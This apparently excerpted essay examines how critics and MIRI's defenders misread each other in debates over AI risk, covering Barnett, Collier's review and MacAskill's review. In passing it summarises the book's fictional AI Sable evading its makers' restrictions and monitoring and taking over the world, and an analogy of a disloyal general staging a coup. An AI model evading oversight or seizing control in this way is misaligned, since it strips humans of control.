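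Barnett anticipated the reply and tried to answer it in advance. He wrote that MIRI's writers had never thought an AI would fail to *understand* human values, and that they had always expected extra difficulty in making it *care* about them. His point concerned a task between these two, which he called the "value identification problem". The task is to get reliable judgements of good and bad outcomes out of a machine in a form people can use. It requires more than understanding, because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett said that MIRI's writers had described this task as hard, and that GPT-4 could do it almost as well as an ordinary person.

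Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said that anyone who believed they had shown otherwise by "clever textual close reading" had reached a contradiction and should start again. He had always thought the hard part was shaping what an AI wants, and he said better predictions help with that only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes a target that is already hard to hit much smaller.

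Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. He suspected Yudkowsky was replying to "a stock character", a composite of people who had made a cruder version of the argument. Soares also thought Barnett had misunderstood him, although he could not quickly say how, and quoted his own paper on value learning as evidence. Barnett explained again that his point was about specifying human values, not about whether an AI would understand them. Soares apologised for making him repeat himself, but said he could still only half see what Barnett meant.

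The older texts contain support for both sides.

| Text | What helps Barnett | What helps MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's paper on value learning (2016) | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended" |
| Soares's talk (2017) | Much of the critical work is designing a good way for an AI to learn what people value | The rest of that work is making sure the AI pursues what it has learned |
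| MIRI's technical agenda (2017) | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | Developers must deliberately build a system to pursue the intended goals, even if it can work them out |
| A page on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed (about 2017) | A function that gave the true value of any state of the world would probably solve "the whole problem" | The function must capture human values "in all its glory", a higher standard than ordinary human judgement |

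Barnett is right on one important historical point, that MIRI's writers described specifying what people want as one of two hard problems. Soares's quotation shows that they also knew about the other, as Barnett had already said. But the agenda is less embarrassing for MIRI than Barnett suggests. It compares values to pictures of cats, which programmers cannot define by hand but a computer can learn to recognise from examples. GPT-4 also learned about values from examples, so its success is roughly what that comparison would lead one to hope for.

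The Arbital page is Barnett's strongest evidence and also the hardest to interpret. It describes a function that starts from a complete physical description of the universe, while GPT-4 starts from text. Barnett admits he is asking only for the judgement of an ordinary person. He thinks this should be enough, because Yudkowsky has written elsewhere that he does not require perfect alignment, only an AI that will not kill everyone. However, a rough guide to human values might be good enough for a weak system but not for a very powerful one, whose search for whatever scores highest could find the guide's mistakes.

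The jargon made things worse, because Barnett had put his objection into insiders' vocabulary, as they ask critics to do, and had picked up a term they had barely defined. When Bensinger looked up "value identification problem" on Arbital, he found a page of three sentences, and a search for the term on MIRI's own website returned nothing. Another alignment researcher told Barnett that he had basically not understood MIRI's argument, but also said that nobody had ever explained the relevant parts very clearly. The researcher called those parts "damned annoyingly difficult to explain" and said most of the published arguments were leaky analogies for them. If that is true, Barnett could not have learned the correct version by reading more carefully.

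A bystander in the discussion eventually wrote a summary that Barnett called reasonably accurate. In that summary, MIRI's writers think an AI is very unlikely to end up caring about human values by chance, because those values are a small and complicated target. Barnett replies that developers can now describe the target very briefly, by telling the AI to ask GPT what is good. Somebody objected that "dial a random phone number" is just as brief an instruction, and that reaching a wise person that way would not solve the alignment problem. Others thought this was a poor comparison because a language model, unlike a stranger on the phone, could be part of the system and follow all of its reasoning.

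By this point the two sides were disagreeing about AI rather than about who had said what. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a sensible middle position. A system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but current systems learn such concepts very early in their development, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives too. If so, GPT-4 is some evidence for optimism even about the problem Yudkowsky considers hardest, though much weaker evidence than if understanding honesty were the same as caring about it.

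The charge of misunderstanding mostly fails in Barnett's case. Yudkowsky corrected a premise that Barnett had not misread, and the historical part of Barnett's objection still stands. His conclusion about how much GPT-4 should reassure people is weaker, because it depends on what the bystander's summary left open. Bensinger did admit being wrong on one point, since he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a more exact admission of the same kind. It lowers the estimated chance of disaster from one route, in which training a system only to predict text produces a dangerous agent, from 5–10% to 1–5%, and adds that this route was never the main worry. There would have been much less to argue about if MIRI's writers had given figures like these for each of their worries.

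A year later, Barnett had not changed his mind, but thought he had been "too careless" with his language and had made a predictable misreading easier. He also regretted answering the problem as MIRI framed it. He restated his argument more plainly, saying that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal so literally that it would be dangerous, and that language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer called the original post extremely important but blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress. Another blamed the defenders for attacking claims that Barnett had not made.

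### One chance or several

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to reach people who had read none of their earlier work. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so developers can neither choose nor inspect what the systems end up wanting. They also argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no use for a world full of people, and that humanity would get only one try at making such a system safe. In the middle chapters, a fictional AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight, gets around the restrictions its makers trained into it, and goes on to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares want to outlaw owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. When the book came out, companies were using tens of thousands of chips to train a leading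 system.

Clara Collier, who counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. Her review, *More Was Possible*, objects that their argument depends on a sudden leap in ability that they barely mention. They say we will fail because we cannot learn from our mistakes. But if AI improves gradually, Collier argued, developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems and apply the lessons to stronger ones. She reported that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, had told her his arguments did not depend on a fast leap, but she disagreed.

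Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied on LessWrong in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials). He pointed out that Sable does not rapidly improve its own intelligence until after it controls the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument did not require an intelligence explosion. Harms also disputed Collier's claim that they consider research on existing systems useless. They call some of the researchers who do it heroes, and in his view they regard the work as insufficient, not irrelevant. He compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have plenty of experience with spacecraft, but it would not give them a second attempt if they had time for only one.

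Collier agreed that her description of the sudden leap was inaccurate, saying she had tried several wordings and "went with the most extreme formulation". But she stood by a narrower claim, that the book's argument makes sense only if the first really dangerous system differs radically from those before it. If Sable merely does more of what earlier systems did, she asked, why would nothing developers learned from controlling those systems help them control Sable?

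Collier also questioned Harms's explanation that the "It" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. She replied that such a system could take over the world by definition, but somebody still has to show that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of it. Biologists had told her that the kind of engineering in these stories would need many slow experiments, however intelligent the machine was. Harms's definition therefore contains a claim that needs its own defence.

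Another commenter agreed with Collier's narrower point and compared AI to a technology for genetically improving people. Each generation might be more capable than the last and hold more of the important jobs, without anyone ever creating "the superhuman" on a particular day and having to get it right. A defender replied that the argument concerns the first system people could not contain if it went wrong, whatever its level of ability, and that anyone who thinks no such system will ever exist should reject that premise openly. This reply states the disagreement better than the original review or the rebuttal did.

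Both sides made factual mistakes. Collier wrote that Sable invents a way of reasoning without human words, but a commenter quoted the passage in which the book's fictional engineers build this in from the start. A second commenter noticed that the correction changed little, because later in the story Sable's thinking does turn into something like a new language, its makers' monitoring fails, and its abilities grow. Collier could make the same point by citing that part of the story instead. Harms also misread Collier. She had written that current methods do "a reasonably good job" of preventing open hostility from chatbots, and he offered to bet her that researchers had not solved alignment for current systems. A reader pointed out that this was a different claim.

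Collier wrote that Yudkowsky's old argument was about an AI's values changing suddenly as it improved itself. Harms answered that "to my memory this was never the argument", and elsewhere he imagined what Yudkowsky would say to her. Someone who knows Yudkowsky's work well may imagine his reply accurately, but Collier could not check it. She also complained that many of her critics understood MIRI's case deeply and were defending the best version of it, when she had reviewed the version in the book.

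Collier had misdescribed the book, as Harms showed by citing it. But a narrower form of her objection survived, because Harms ended up agreeing that the book does not prove that extinction is certain. He had read it as an argument for expecting disaster, while Collier had judged it by the claim in its title. She remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares did not call it *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, a claim she would accept.

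### When the defender misreads the critic

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, posted a short review of the same book that got more than 100,000 views. He called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" but found the arguments disappointing. He expected people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. He also thought the proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments handled it badly, and distracted from more practical measures.

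In a long reply, Bensinger said that MacAskill was one of a group who had held misconceptions about MIRI's arguments for some time and had been "a bit blinded" by them when reading the book. He then described what he took to be MacAskill's own position. MacAskill answered that Bensinger was the one who had misunderstood.

| What Bensinger took MacAskill to think | What MacAskill said he thinks |
|---|---|
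| Governments should more or less sit back and let companies build superintelligence | He wants society to have the option of slowing AI development down |
| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He disagrees, and thinks more options are better in general |
| AI that does AI research will not speed progress up too much | He expects a massive acceleration, though smaller than some people predict |
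| The world should build superintelligence as fast as possible | He has written about the need to slow the most dangerous period, but leans towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good |
| The people who build superintelligence will use its power wisely | He expects humanity to waste much of the future even if alignment goes well |

MacAskill's complaint does well on the test. He quoted Bensinger's sentences, said which ones were wrong, and linked to interviews and essays in which he had already stated his views. He also admitted that Bensinger had some excuse, because his own sentence about the ban was poorly worded and readers who did not know his other work could have missed how alarming he found the situation. As the table shows, he did not reject every part of Bensinger's description.

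This confusion came from ordinary language, not technical terms. Bensinger explained that he had thought "enormously important" might be a polite phrase for a risk of 1 in 10,000. He also wondered whether an Oxford philosopher might use it for something other people would call an emergency. MacAskill had put the risk at 1% to 10% in a podcast interview, and repeating that figure in the review would have prevented this part of the misunderstanding. Ordinary language is easier for outsiders to read, but words like "important" and "worrying" can describe probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

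Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who knows both men's views, told Bensinger that his description was "a ridiculous straw man". Shlegeris had also asked Claude to compare the description with the review. Claude's answer, based on the review alone, was that the description was inaccurate and unfair. He suggested that Bensinger check his summaries this way. MacAskill had similarly asked GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book, to keep his own biases out of the summary. A chatbot can't decide who is right about AI, but a writer about to accuse somebody of a misunderstanding should probably consult one, since it takes only a minute and the chatbot has no reputation at stake in the quarrel.

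Bensinger put a correction at the top of his reply and admitted that he had been overconfident. He still thought that most readers would have read the review the same way, and he complained that nobody seemed equally interested in how often people misdescribed MIRI. Once he understood MacAskill's position, he concluded that they agreed on most of the practical questions MIRI cared about, including whether a slowdown would be good in principle.

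Part of Bensinger's reply did not depend on the mistaken description. Like Harms, he said that critics wrongly describe the book as holding that work on current AI is irrelevant, when it holds that such work is insufficient. To explain why gradual progress might not help, he imagined a ruler who feels safe because a general receives only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests of the general's loyalty before a coup is possible are weak evidence of what the general will do once it is.

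MacAskill accepted the change from "irrelevant" to "insufficient" but asked how anybody could be so confident that all current and future work would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time from other safety measures. The story of the general shows that loyalty tests can fail, but not that they nearly always will, and some generals with large armies stay loyal. Collier had raised much the same question. In both cases a defender corrected the critic's description of the argument, but the critic's doubt about its certainty remained.

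Bensinger's colleague Harms was more willing to learn from the review. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, he thanked MacAskill for it and agreed that the comparison between AI training and evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on is informative but of limited value. He still disagreed with MacAskill's conclusion. Evidently, some of the review's criticism was useful to MIRI despite the misconceptions Bensinger saw in it.

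### Would more reading have helped?

The table applies the four questions to each accusation. MacAskill's exchange appears twice because each man accused the other.

| Who was told they had misunderstood | Restated acceptably? | Misread premise named? | Older text cited? | Does the objection then fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who would just unplug an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its bare form |
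| Barnett | Only by a bystander | No, he had not misread it | Yes, but the texts support both sides | No, though his conclusion is weaker |
| Collier | In part | Yes | Yes, the book | No, a narrower version survives |
| MacAskill, by Bensinger | No | Yes | Yes, the book | No, his doubt about certainty survives |
| Bensinger, by MacAskill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Lack of reading cannot explain the disputes with Barnett, Collier and MacAskill. Barnett supported his post with thirteen footnotes and long quotations from MIRI's papers, talks and essays. Collier knew the earlier debate well enough to advise newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead of the new book, because she thought the posts made the case better. MacAskill had spent years among the people who make these arguments. Bensinger, for his part, misread a short review.

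These three critics are also not outsiders in the usual sense. Collier calls herself a rationalist, the LessWrong community's name for its members, and MacAskill helped to found a closely related movement. If people this close to the arguments can spend weeks failing to agree on what the arguments are, an economist who spends a weekend reading a few dozen essays should not expect to avoid the accusation. The economist would do better to restate one published passage in a sentence or two and ask its author whether the restatement is fair before criticising it. An author who agrees cannot easily claim later that the critic misunderstood, and one who disagrees has to say what is wrong. Either answer would take the author a few minutes, far less time than Barnett's discussion took to produce a summary that he accepted.

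Well-read critics do seem to get a better hearing, or at least longer answers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all personally replied to Barnett, Harms went through Collier's review almost line by line, and Bensinger wrote thousands of words about a review short enough for a social media post. People who suggest unplugging the computer usually get a link or a rejection from the moderators. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, also got a warm reception for *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a detailed response to an interview. One grateful reader with no background in machine learning found it so dense that they wrote their own summary.

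But reading may not be the reason for this attention. MacAskill is famous, Collier was writing for a magazine that many people on LessWrong read, and Barnett was already a familiar figure there. An unknown statistician who had read just as much might have had no reply. Barnett and MacAskill both found that long replies are not always accurate. Familiarity does not make a critic easy to follow, either. One forum user complained that Barnett's posts were framed so strangely that they were not worth untangling. Another, who blamed inferential distance, pointed out that outsiders sometimes feel the same way about effective altruists and rationalists.

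Four chosen cases cannot show how often critics have misunderstood. The exchanges with Barnett, Collier and MacAskill became well known because they were long and nobody won quickly. When a critic makes a simple mistake and accepts the correction, the conversation ends after two comments and few people remember it, so defenders are probably right more often than the famous disputes suggest. Even four cases drawn at random would be weak evidence. If none were a plain misunderstanding, the true share could still be as high as 53%, because at that rate four random cases would include no plain misunderstandings about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

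A researcher could get a useful estimate by randomly sampling 100 LessWrong replies that accuse a critic of misunderstanding, and asking judges from inside and outside the community to apply the four questions to each. A result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The judges' disagreements would also be informative, since insiders might find a restatement fair when outsiders, or the critic, did not.
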